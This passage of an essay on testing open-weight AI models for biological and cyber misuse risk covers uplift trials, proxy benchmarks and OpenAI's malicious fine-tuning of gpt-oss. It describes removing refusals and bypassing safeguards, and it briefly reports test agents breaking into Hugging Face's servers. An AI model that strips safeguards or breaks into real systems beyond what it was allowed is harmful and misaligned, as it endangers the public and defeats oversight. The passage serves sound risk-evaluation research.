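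Because the two-year-old open model doesn't change, testers can compare new models with it every year and see how the danger grows. They can't do this if the comparison model changes with each release. The best current open model suits a developer's immediate decision, and OpenAI relied on this kind of comparison when it judged that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. But if testers remove M-2's refusals and leave the older model's in place, part of the measured uplift will come from the unequal treatment. Testers should prepare both models with the same care, because an attacker can uncensor either one.

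If the comparison is with a closed model, the result depends on whether its safeguards are on. Anyone who argues that attackers could use a closed service instead should test that service as the public gets it, including its filters and its closure of suspicious accounts. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work, so participants in the baseline group should be free to try to bypass them. A closed model with its safeguards switched off is a useful reference for ability, but few attackers have access to one.

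Testers can compare a model with human experts in two ways. In the table, the expert is an accomplice the attacker might recruit, and M-2 is a poor substitute. But real experts are expensive and may refuse or call the police, so a model that gives half as much help to anyone who downloads it could still be the greater danger. Testers also give experts the same questions as the model and compare the scores. If the model scores higher, it can supply a lot of knowledge, but the result doesn't measure uplift, because no beginner has tried to use that knowledge.

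For a decision about release, the comparison group should have the tools an attacker would use if the developer kept the weights private. These are usually the best mix of web search, downloadable models and closed services, and participants should be free to choose among them. The M-2 protocol leaves out closed services, so its baseline is slightly too weak. Testers who use a single baseline should at least state which of the claims in the table they are testing.

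### How small steps add up

Comparing each model with the best one already available has a serious defect, the ratchet problem, when many models follow one another. Each release may add little to the last and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the comparison can miss how much the total has risen. The figures below are again invented and use the same task, with a success rate of 12 per cent for web search alone.

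| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second | 34% | 12 points | 22 points |
| Third | 45% | 11 points | 33 points |
| Fourth | 57% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Fifth | 68% | 11 points | 56 points |

If 15 percentage points is the smallest uplift that matters, each of the five releases passes when compared with its predecessor (or, for the first, with web search). Yet over the five releases, beginners' success rate has risen from just over one in ten to about two in three, even though every test was done correctly.

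Limited statistical sensitivity can have the same effect. A study like RAND's, which could detect a change of about 1 point, would probably miss a gain of 0.9. Five such gains in a row would raise the average plan's score from 3.5 to 8, which on RAND's scale means likely to succeed, yet each study could find no significant difference.

The remedy is a separate threshold for absolute risk. The two sides might agree that no model should be published if an uncensored copy lets more than 40 per cent of beginners succeed, whatever else is available. In the table, the third release exceeds that threshold. Because the threshold concerns harm, testers should measure success against current defences. The same model will then rightly score lower if companies become better protected.

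An absolute threshold still needs an argument for its level. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* sets one at the point where models significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which no open model had reached that level and closed models had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, to which the essay attributes about 30 million deaths. The essay puts that chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year and calls its estimate quite uncertain. A chance of 0.1 per cent would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and 100,000 would require 0.33 per cent. Because the essay compares against a fixed hypothetical world, its baseline does not rise when a competitor publishes a slightly weaker model.

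Supporters of open weights can reply that once the third release is on thousands of private computers, withholding the fourth prevents only the last 12 points of harm and gives up all of the fourth release's benefits. This is correct for a single developer, and it is why marginal risk remains relevant after a model has passed the absolute threshold. But every developer can use the same argument in turn, so an absolute threshold does the most good if developers adopt it together, before any downloadable model has reached it.

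The ratchet also distorts comparisons of cost and benefit when the two have different baselines. M-2's benefit of $150 million a year might be measured against having no open model, while its harm is measured as the 9 points it adds beyond the best current one. At $10 million a point, the harm is $90 million, so publication looks like an easy choice. But most users could get much of the same benefit from the model they already have, so the benefit has to be measured against that model too.

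### How far open models trail closed ones

Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones helps to show when an absolute threshold might matter. If a closed model crosses the threshold, the lag gives a rough idea of how soon a downloadable model will do the same.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rates models' general capability on a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its May 2026 figures show that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI had earlier measured it at three months, or 7 points.

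The gap varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, on which open models had been catching up. This trend is consistent with the slight widening that Epoch found, because the two organizations measured different abilities over different periods.

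Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The paper also mentions that private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often use outside hosting companies to run them, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

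Epoch lists models under their developers' version names, which suggests that it scored them as published, without malicious fine-tuning. An attacker can train an open model further for one task but has much less freedom to do so with a closed one, so the open model's lag on that task could be shorter than the index implies. An open model may already be more useful to someone whom a closed service would refuse or ban, even if it is months behind in ability.

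A model can be close to the best models on average and still be far behind on the most dangerous tasks. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in general but trailed them badly on ExploitBench. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with the American models on that test. Anyone forecasting from the average lag would have expected the danger too early with Kimi K3, and anyone extrapolating from Kimi K3's ExploitBench score would have been unprepared for GLM-5.3.

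## Choosing what to measure

Testers who relied on general benchmarks alone, or on ExploitBench alone, would have misjudged Kimi K3. Testers can't start an epidemic or cripple a hospital to find out whether a model would help someone do it, so they use proxy tests, which are harmless tasks that stand in for harmful ones. The proxies that are easiest to run bear little resemblance to real harm, and the most realistic ones take so long that better models are often available before the results appear.

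### Five kinds of measure

The table lists the main measures, from the furthest from real harm to the closest.

| Measure | Cost | Hazard | What a high score shows | What a low score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Hours of computing | Low | The model has facts an attacker might need | It lacks those facts, provided it tried to answer |
| Troubleshooting questions | The same, plus specialists to write and check the questions | Low to moderate, since a leaked test points to the hard parts of the work | It can explain on paper why an experiment failed | Little, if experts score badly too |
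| Agent tasks in simulated environments | Days of computing and months of building | Moderate, since an agent may escape or leave working attack tools behind | It can complete a chain of steps alone against this target | It can't do so with these tools and this budget |
| Trials with human participants | Months of work and sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars | Moderate to high, since participants learn real skills | People like these do better with the model | They gain little, provided the trial was large enough |
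| Real incidents | Nothing for testers, a great deal for victims | The harm itself | Somebody has caused harm with a model's help | Almost nothing for open-weight models, because nobody monitors private copies |

The table leaves out refusal rates because they measure a model's willingness to comply. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the first open-weight model from the developer Reflection, refuses or steers away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests.

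Human trials are slow in other fields too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomized trial of a language model in medicine tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). A developer about to publish weights can't wait that long. Testers can shorten the delay by running the cheap tests on the older model from a finished trial. They can then compare its scores with how much it helped people in the trial, and use that relation to interpret a new model's scores within days, as long as the relation still holds for newer models.

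### Building a proxy test

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says that someone carrying out a biological attack has to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She considers this whole path very hard to test, so her team and others rely on "snapshots" of parts of it.

To design a test, specialists list the steps needed to cause the harm and pick one that a model might make easier. They replace the dangerous material with a harmless substitute that requires the same skills. For example, they can test whether beginners can produce a virus by having them produce one that doesn't cause disease. They also define success so that an assessor can mark the work without knowing who had the model. Finally, they try the test on people whose ability they already know. If practising virologists do no better than beginners,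 the test isn't measuring skill at virology.

Laws limit how closely a proxy can resemble building a real weapon. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Microsoft researchers designed altered genetic sequences to test the screening of DNA orders, but never made any to check that they worked. They had been warned that doing so might look like weapons development.

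### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure skill at working out why an experiment has gone wrong. The version that Hindustan Times describes has 322 questions. For each one, the person or model must pick out every correct statement from a list. Guessing gives a 1 in 16 chance of getting the whole set right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, so low scores are normal even for competent people.

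| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 5.1% |
| Experts with web search | 22.2% |
| Novices with web search and models from mid-2025 | 27.7% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |

The novice scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI's research division, SecureBio and others. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions from six tests, including 60 from the virology test. They alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer design and coding tasks, each working either only with models or only without them. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

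Participants with models did better on seven of the eight tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times as high. Their figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes on the virology test, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

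The models usually scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, novices with models 25 per cent and experts 33 per cent. A model's own score can therefore greatly overstate how well a beginner would do with its help. It may also understate how well a beginner would do, as on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 28 per cent and the best model alone 21 per cent.

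A score of 60 per cent on the virology test is good evidence that a model can diagnose failed experiments from a written description. An expert who scores 22 per cent can also do the experiment, so the scores do not mean that the model is nearly three times as good a virologist. Reflection ran the text-only part of the test on Beam and likewise cautions in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

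### How proxy tests go wrong

Leaked answers can inflate a score. A model may have seen the questions during training, and participants may find them online. A few participants in the Scale AI study found questions from two public tests posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one test and asked participants not to look at the answers on the other. Keeping questions private helps prevent leaks. Testers can also write new questions in the same style, since a much lower score on those suggests a leak.

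A test is saturated when scores are so high that the test can no longer distinguish between the cases that matter. Scores on the virology test can still rise above 61 per cent, but models passed the expert average long ago, and a rise to 75 per cent would show little about how much more a beginner could do. Tests can also be too hard. Participants in both groups scored zero on one of the coding tasks in the Scale AI study, so that task could not have revealed a small benefit from the models.

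Some proxies omit the step where the model would have made a difference. Before a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups of participants the key scientific paper, so neither group had to find the relevant research. Those with models scored 53 per cent, and those without scored 58 per cent. This was the only one of the eight tests on which models didn't help, and the researchers think handing out the paper was the reason. If so, the result is weak evidence that models don't help people who have to find the research themselves.

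Marking errors affected the same task. The instructions for human participants accidentally left out a section covering three of the ten marking criteria in the task's last part, so the researchers marked people on seven criteria and models on ten. When they ran the models alone, they counted refusals as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. Much of the resulting average therefore reflects the models' willingness to answer, though a reader could mistake it for a measure of ability.

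### Simulated network attacks

In cybersecurity, testers can come much closer to the real task by building a complete company network on isolated machines and letting a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulation called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a 32-step attack that ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. To get there, the model has to explore the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. Each model gets five separate runs and can process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each.

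In a long attack, a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and gets no second attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it completes all 32 steps about 3 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent about 19 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent about half the time. Testers who record only complete attacks would see near-zero scores for several generations of models and then a sudden jump. The Last Ones groups its steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each, so testers can see how far models progress before they can finish the chain.

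Open-weight models are catching up with closed models on cyber tasks, so a team deciding whether to publish weights should measure how far the model gets along the attack chain and how quickly its predecessors advanced.

Real incidents can partly settle whether simulated companies are too easy to attack. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, which is strong evidence that such systems can succeed against real targets as well as mock ones.

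Biologists have fewer tests of this kind. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents could choose and operate specialized biological tools. The agents managed the first interactions with the tools, so they could make such tools accessible to people with less expertise. The researchers recommend testing next whether agents can design anything with the tools.

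### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and tested beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the whole procedure.

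All 153 participants first received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with language models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

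Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial was expensive. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. At the $28 an hour that Scale AI paid its non-coding participants, their time alone would have cost about $630,000.

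The pre-registered primary endpoint, the main result the researchers had committed in advance to measuring, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three. Hong and colleagues reported several of the other results as differences and ratios, which the table converts into success rates.

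| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference on this task was significant (80 against 63 per cent), but the researchers did not correct for testing five tasks. If the models had made no difference and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one result this good would still have been about 12 per cent.

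The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them got that far. These results are weaker evidence than 22 independent ones would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a combined analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial most reasonably suggests a modest benefit but doesn't prove one.

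Hong and colleagues list several limits of their trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of this kind. Participants could choose what to work on and had to succeed at some tasks before starting others, so the results for individual tasks are harder to interpret. The trial was designed for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but far fewer people succeeded, so it was too small to detect a moderate effect. The researchers also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do.

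### Could the assistants refuse?

If the models in the trial often refused to help, the result would be weak evidence about uncensored models. The tested models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Hong and colleagues describe no change to the models themselves, so the models presumably kept their refusal training. But they had little reason to refuse, because the materials were harmless and the techniques are routine in many laboratories. The failures the researchers describe are wrong answers, especially incorrect DNA sequences and unsuitable materials.

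Uncensored copies of the same models would therefore probably have helped these participants about as much. This makes the trial more relevant to open weights than RAND's 2023 study, in which one model refused many detailed questions. But the trial can't show how much removing refusals would help someone who openly asks about a dangerous pathogen.

The models in the Scale AI study had their ordinary safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty with these safeguards. The evidence for this figure is weak. It is the share of participants whose written comments showed no sign of difficulty, and none of the suggested questions for those comments was directly about safeguards. The automated labelling also detected model refusals in the comments of 22 per cent of participants working without models, compared with 25 per cent of those who had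 them, so either the labelling was unreliable or many participants broke the rules by using models.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies appeared in the same month and seem to conflict. Models greatly improved beginners' answers in one but made no clear difference to their laboratory work in the other. The age of the models can't explain the difference, since both teams used models from mid-2025 and the Active Site participants even received GPT-5 during the trial.

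Hands-on skill is a more promising explanation. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn through apprenticeship and repeated failure, much as plumbers and surgeons do, and that written instructions leave out much of what they know. Even moving liquid with a pipette sometimes takes students more than 50 attempts. The Active Site participants seem to have needed more than written instructions, since both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

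But hands-on skill does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging the cells by eye. Models did not help with assembling DNA, where participants first had to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments. That part is close to a written test, and the models often got it wrong. The format of the questions may matter more, because the Virology Capabilities Test lists the correct statements among wrong ones, while participants in the laboratory had to get a complete and correct answer from the model without such a list.

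A model's errors do more harm when users trust them. Joe Torres, one of the Active Site researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. A beginner can't easily recognize these, and in a laboratory may lose days before the experiment fails. On the written tests, participants who deferred to the models tended to score better, because the models were right more often than the novices. Even so, when participants with models said they were completely certain, their average score was only about 45 per cent. This explanation fits both studies, but neither varied how much participants trusted the models. The Active Site trial did show that people who used the models more did no better.

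Low statistical power explains part of the conflict, but probably not all of it. A trial with nine successes could easily miss a real benefit. Even so, models could plausibly have raised the success rate on a typical laboratory task to at most about 2.6 times the rate without them, while accuracy on the written tests rose about 3.5 times. These ratios come from different tasks and methods, so the comparison is rough. Models most likely helped beginners in the laboratory, but much less than their effect on written answers would suggest.

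### Evidence from later in 2026

Four frontier models with better biological skills appeared in the six months Active Site took to publish its results, and Torres thinks these models are less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences. A trial with current models might therefore find a larger benefit on the DNA task. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026.

In Anthropic's tests of its newer Mythos and Opus models, biologists with doctorates worked much faster with the models than with the internet alone and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments, according to Hindustan Times. But every plan contained an error that would have made the experiment fail, and the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, suggests that people with advanced degrees might gain more than beginners,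 so a trial with novices can't settle a claim about trained biologists.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports a 2026 laboratory result in which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. This is strong evidence that AI can help design a functioning virus, but it does not measure uplift for beginners, because experts did the work.

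No published laboratory trial appears to have given beginners an uncensored open-weight model. Participants in the 2023 hackathon used one, but only to plan on paper, and there was no comparison group. Guerra's team found open-weight models comparable to frontier models, but tested the models themselves rather than people using them. A direct test would repeat the Active Site design with three groups: internet only, an open-weight model with its refusals, and an uncensored copy of the same model.

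### What an easier step can rule out

Until somebody runs such a trial, testers can learn a good deal from steps that are easier than the whole attack. If an attacker must complete a certain step, the chance of completing the attack can't be higher than the chance of completing that step:

P(attack) = P(step) × P(everything else, given the step) ≤ P(step)

Suppose that 2 per cent of beginners with an uncensored copy of M-2 can get into the test company's network. Then at most about 2 per cent can take it over, so M-2 can't raise their success rate by 15 percentage points. The low score on this easy step rules out the danger claim without further tests. If 90 per cent got in, that would not establish the danger claim, because the share who take over the network could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. The gap between completing one step and completing them all can be wide. In the Active Site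 results, 69 per cent of the people with models grew the cells but only 5 per cent completed all three core tasks.

A low score on one step doesn't show that a model is harmless if people can get around that step. A model that can't turn software flaws into attacks may still help someone who breaks in with a stolen password, and a beginner who can't assemble DNA might pay someone else to do it. Testers should ask specialists to look for ways around a step before relying on a low score.

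A test also fails if it is harder than the step it is meant to measure. Expert virologists average 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model that scores 15 per cent might still give useful advice. Active Site had the same problem with its virus task, because it set a target that was too high for the small amounts of material it supplied. It lowered the target to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended, but before the researchers knew which participants were in which group. Had they kept the original target, they could have mistaken a shortage of material for a lack of skill.

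A low score understates what the model can do if the model refused, the testers gave it poor tools or participants didn't know how to use it. Even a correctly measured low success rate may be too high if many people try. At 2 per cent, a thousand attackers would produce about 20 successes, so a claim that a model is harmless needs a lower limit on the success rate if it covers total damage than if it covers a single attacker.

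These differences give the two sides reasons to choose different measures. A supporter of releasing M-2 should look for an easy step that every attacker needs and show that an uncensored copy barely helps with it. A critic who wants to show that M-2 is dangerous has to test the whole chain, or as much of it as is legal and safe. The two sides can save money by agreeing in advance to test the necessary step first and to pay for the full four-week trial only if enough beginners with M-2 succeed at that step.

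## How much effort to put into drawing out dangerous capabilities

A model's score on a harmful task depends partly on how hard testers try to get it to perform well. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, questions about creating biological threats. It scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it further, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A tester who relied on the first score would have called the model harmless, even though any competent attacker could remove the refusals.

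A weak attempt to draw out dangerous capabilities makes every model look safe, so it is hardly a severe test of the claim that a model is harmless. Testers have to decide before they start which methods to try, how much to spend and when to stop.

### Refusals, tools, retries and training

The cheapest step is to remove the model's refusals. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, measures how much this matters by multiplying two numbers:

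effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model's effective capability is its accuracy (the share of hazardous-knowledge questions it answers correctly) multiplied by its compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it complies with). The safety gap is the difference in effective capability before and after testers remove the safeguards. For example, a model that answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly but complies with only 5 per cent of harmful requests has an effective capability of 3.5 per cent. If an uncensored copy answers 69 per cent correctly and complies with 98 per cent of harmful requests, its effective capability is about 68 per cent, even though its accuracy is no higher.

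Testers can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a scaffold, which is the software that lets it take an action, read the result and choose the next one. Mistakes in this setup are easy to miss. Meta gives an example in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, its notes on running a small open-weight model released in August 2026. If the software leaves too little room for the model's reasoning, the model produces no answer, with no explanation in the logs, and an automated test counts the missing answer as wrong. Real attackers also give models tools. In the same month, Axios reported that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

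Repeated attempts help more when the user can tell which ones worked. Someone who attacks a server can see whether an attempt worked and keep trying until one does. A beginner who asks a model the same biology question ten times may have no way to tell which answer is right. The beginner could take the most common answer, but this fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

The most expensive method is to train the model further on tasks that resemble the harmful one. This requires computing power, people who know how to train models, and specialists to collect good material. It can also raise the model's ability, whereas removing refusals only exposes abilities the model already has.

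### Matching the budget to the attacker

How hard testers should try to draw out dangerous capabilities depends on the attacker in the threat model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, produced the framework together. The last column of the table adds the minimum a tester would have to do to match each group.

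| Attacker | What they can do with the weights | What the tester should at least try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Run the model with ready-made software and published jailbreaks | The uncensored copies and bypass tools already online |
| Skilled developer | Fine-tune or edit the model on one machine | Removing refusals, simple tools and light training |
| Professional team | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | Good scaffolds, many attempts and thorough training on the subject |
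| Well-resourced actor | Work on the scale of a developer, with data of their own | All of this at a developer's standard, with material from specialists |

Most people are in the first group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and it names highly motivated attackers as the concern. But the groups are connected because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

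It therefore helps to budget separately for preparing the model and for using it. Only one team has to pay for the preparation, because everyone else can copy the result, but each attacker has to pay to use the model. The M-2 protocol gives the beginners $10,000 but sets no budget for the specialists who prepare the uncensored copy. If the two sides think a team willing to share its work might spend $1 million, the specialists should have $1 million too, even though no beginner could afford it.

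A model's size also affects who can use it. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because others can't easily run or fine-tune them. Muse Glimmer fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so many more people could misuse it, though it is a weaker model.

Testers can also spend too much. If a model becomes dangerous only after $50 million of further training, that result shows something about what governments and very large companies could do with it, but little about what criminals could do. A supporter of open weights could fairly reject it as evidence about beginners.

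Published weights stay available while attackers' methods improve, so the budget needs a margin. If the cost of reaching a given score falls by half every so many years, the testers can calculate what they should spend today to match a later attacker:

tester's budget = attacker's budget × 2^(years ahead ÷ years for the cost to halve)

If an attacker has $1 million, the cost of drawing out a given capability halves every year, and the test result should hold for two years, testers would need to spend $4 million. The halving time is invented, but testers could estimate a real one by applying today's methods to a two-year-old open model and comparing the cost of reaching a given score with what people paid for the same score when the model came out.

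Spending more on testing can't show what a model could do with techniques that haven't been invented yet, so the score limit also needs a margin. If the two sides in the M-2 protocol expect later methods to add as many as 5 points, the supporter should have to show an uplift below 10 points instead of 15. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

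They also link the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that is more capable than those models calls for the most intensive evaluation, while one well below them calls only for lighter measures. This saves effort on models that probably add little risk, but because the best closed models keep improving, testers should also set a fixed level of capability above which every release gets the most intensive evaluation.

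### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published on 5 August 2025, is the most fully described attempt by a developer to find out what a well-funded attacker could do with its open-weight model. Developers of new open models usually report how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues instead altered gpt-oss as an attacker might, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

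The researchers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for training models, can collect material on harmful subjects and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective internal methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Few outsiders have methods this good, so the study was generous to the attacker in this respect.

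They first made a version that refused almost nothing and kept its performance on general science questions. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity to see whether either reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls "High". In biology, this means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without the model.

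The researchers measured absolute risk against OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. They measured marginal risk against the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent an attacker who gets round the safeguards of a closed service.

#### The biology arm

In the biology arm, the model learned to use a web browser while working on biological questions. The researchers also gave it practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill where it trailed human experts most. They then tested it on four of their own question sets and four from SecureBio. For the one new internal set, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that nobody could find online, and 12 independent experts answered questions about what had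 gone wrong in them. This made it unlikely that the model had seen the answers during training or could look them up.

The fine-tuned model was very good at long written answers but worse than the experts at correcting faulty procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but lower on the other internal tests. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

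The fine-tuned gpt-oss usually outscored the three other open models on OpenAI's own tests, but often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on unwritten knowledge, and its lead over all three on the questions about biological threats was within the margin of error. It clearly beat all of them only on the new set of laboratory problems, where the ordinary gpt-oss also beat them clearly. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the external result compares gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model.

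#### The cyber arm

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and kept professional challenges for the final test. Separating the sets matters because a model can learn the peculiarities of the tasks it practises on, and testers who choose the best of many versions by test score will partly be choosing lucky ones. The researchers also blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

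Training raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Removing refusals and adding a browser had both helped in biology, but they added almost nothing on the cyber tasks. The original model had never refused these tasks. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches. gpt-oss had already had a lot of training in working independently, so a little more on hacking tasks made no great difference.

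The researchers also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger one, and having it propose several next moves and choose the best. Neither method improved results by more than four points. Letting the model start again after each failure was more promising but slow. They estimated from a fitted curve that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live network would probably attract attention.

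Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the 2026 conference version, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe that the net new harm is limited. This is a stronger claim, because results can contribute to a decision to release a model without showing that the release will do little harm.

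### Which way the flaws push the verdict

Wallace and colleagues list the weaknesses of their study, which don't all bias its results in the same direction. In the table, "understated" means the real risk was probably higher than the study suggests.

| Weakness | Effect on absolute risk | Effect on marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small training sets with gaps in what they cover | Understated | Probably understated, because better training would raise the score of gpt-oss |
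| Simple tools and scaffolds | Understated | Unclear, because better ones would help the other models too |
| No attempt to put back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out | Understated | Understated, if the other models had kept such material |
| No malicious fine-tuning of the other open models | None | Overstated |
| Noisy scores | Less certain in both directions | Less certain, and a small real increase could go unnoticed |
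| Harmless tasks in place of harmful ones | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| No account of how easy each model is to run or fine-tune | Could go either way | Could go either way |

The study fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which strengthens its verdict that gpt-oss adds little marginal risk. An attacker could improve DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model in the same way, which would narrow or reverse gpt-oss's small lead. Gaps in gpt-oss's training material weaken the verdict, but probably by less, since incomplete training should hold a model back less than no training at all. A stronger objection is that the noise, which was several percentage points wide on some tests, could hide a modest increase.

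The filtered material is also less of a worry because restoring it might not add much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biological data sets in the model's original training, but the researchers found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction.

The verdict on absolute risk is weaker, because the flaws with a definite direction all understate what gpt-oss can do. It also depends on a chain of two comparisons:

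ability of fine-tuned gpt-oss ≤ ability of o3 < the High level

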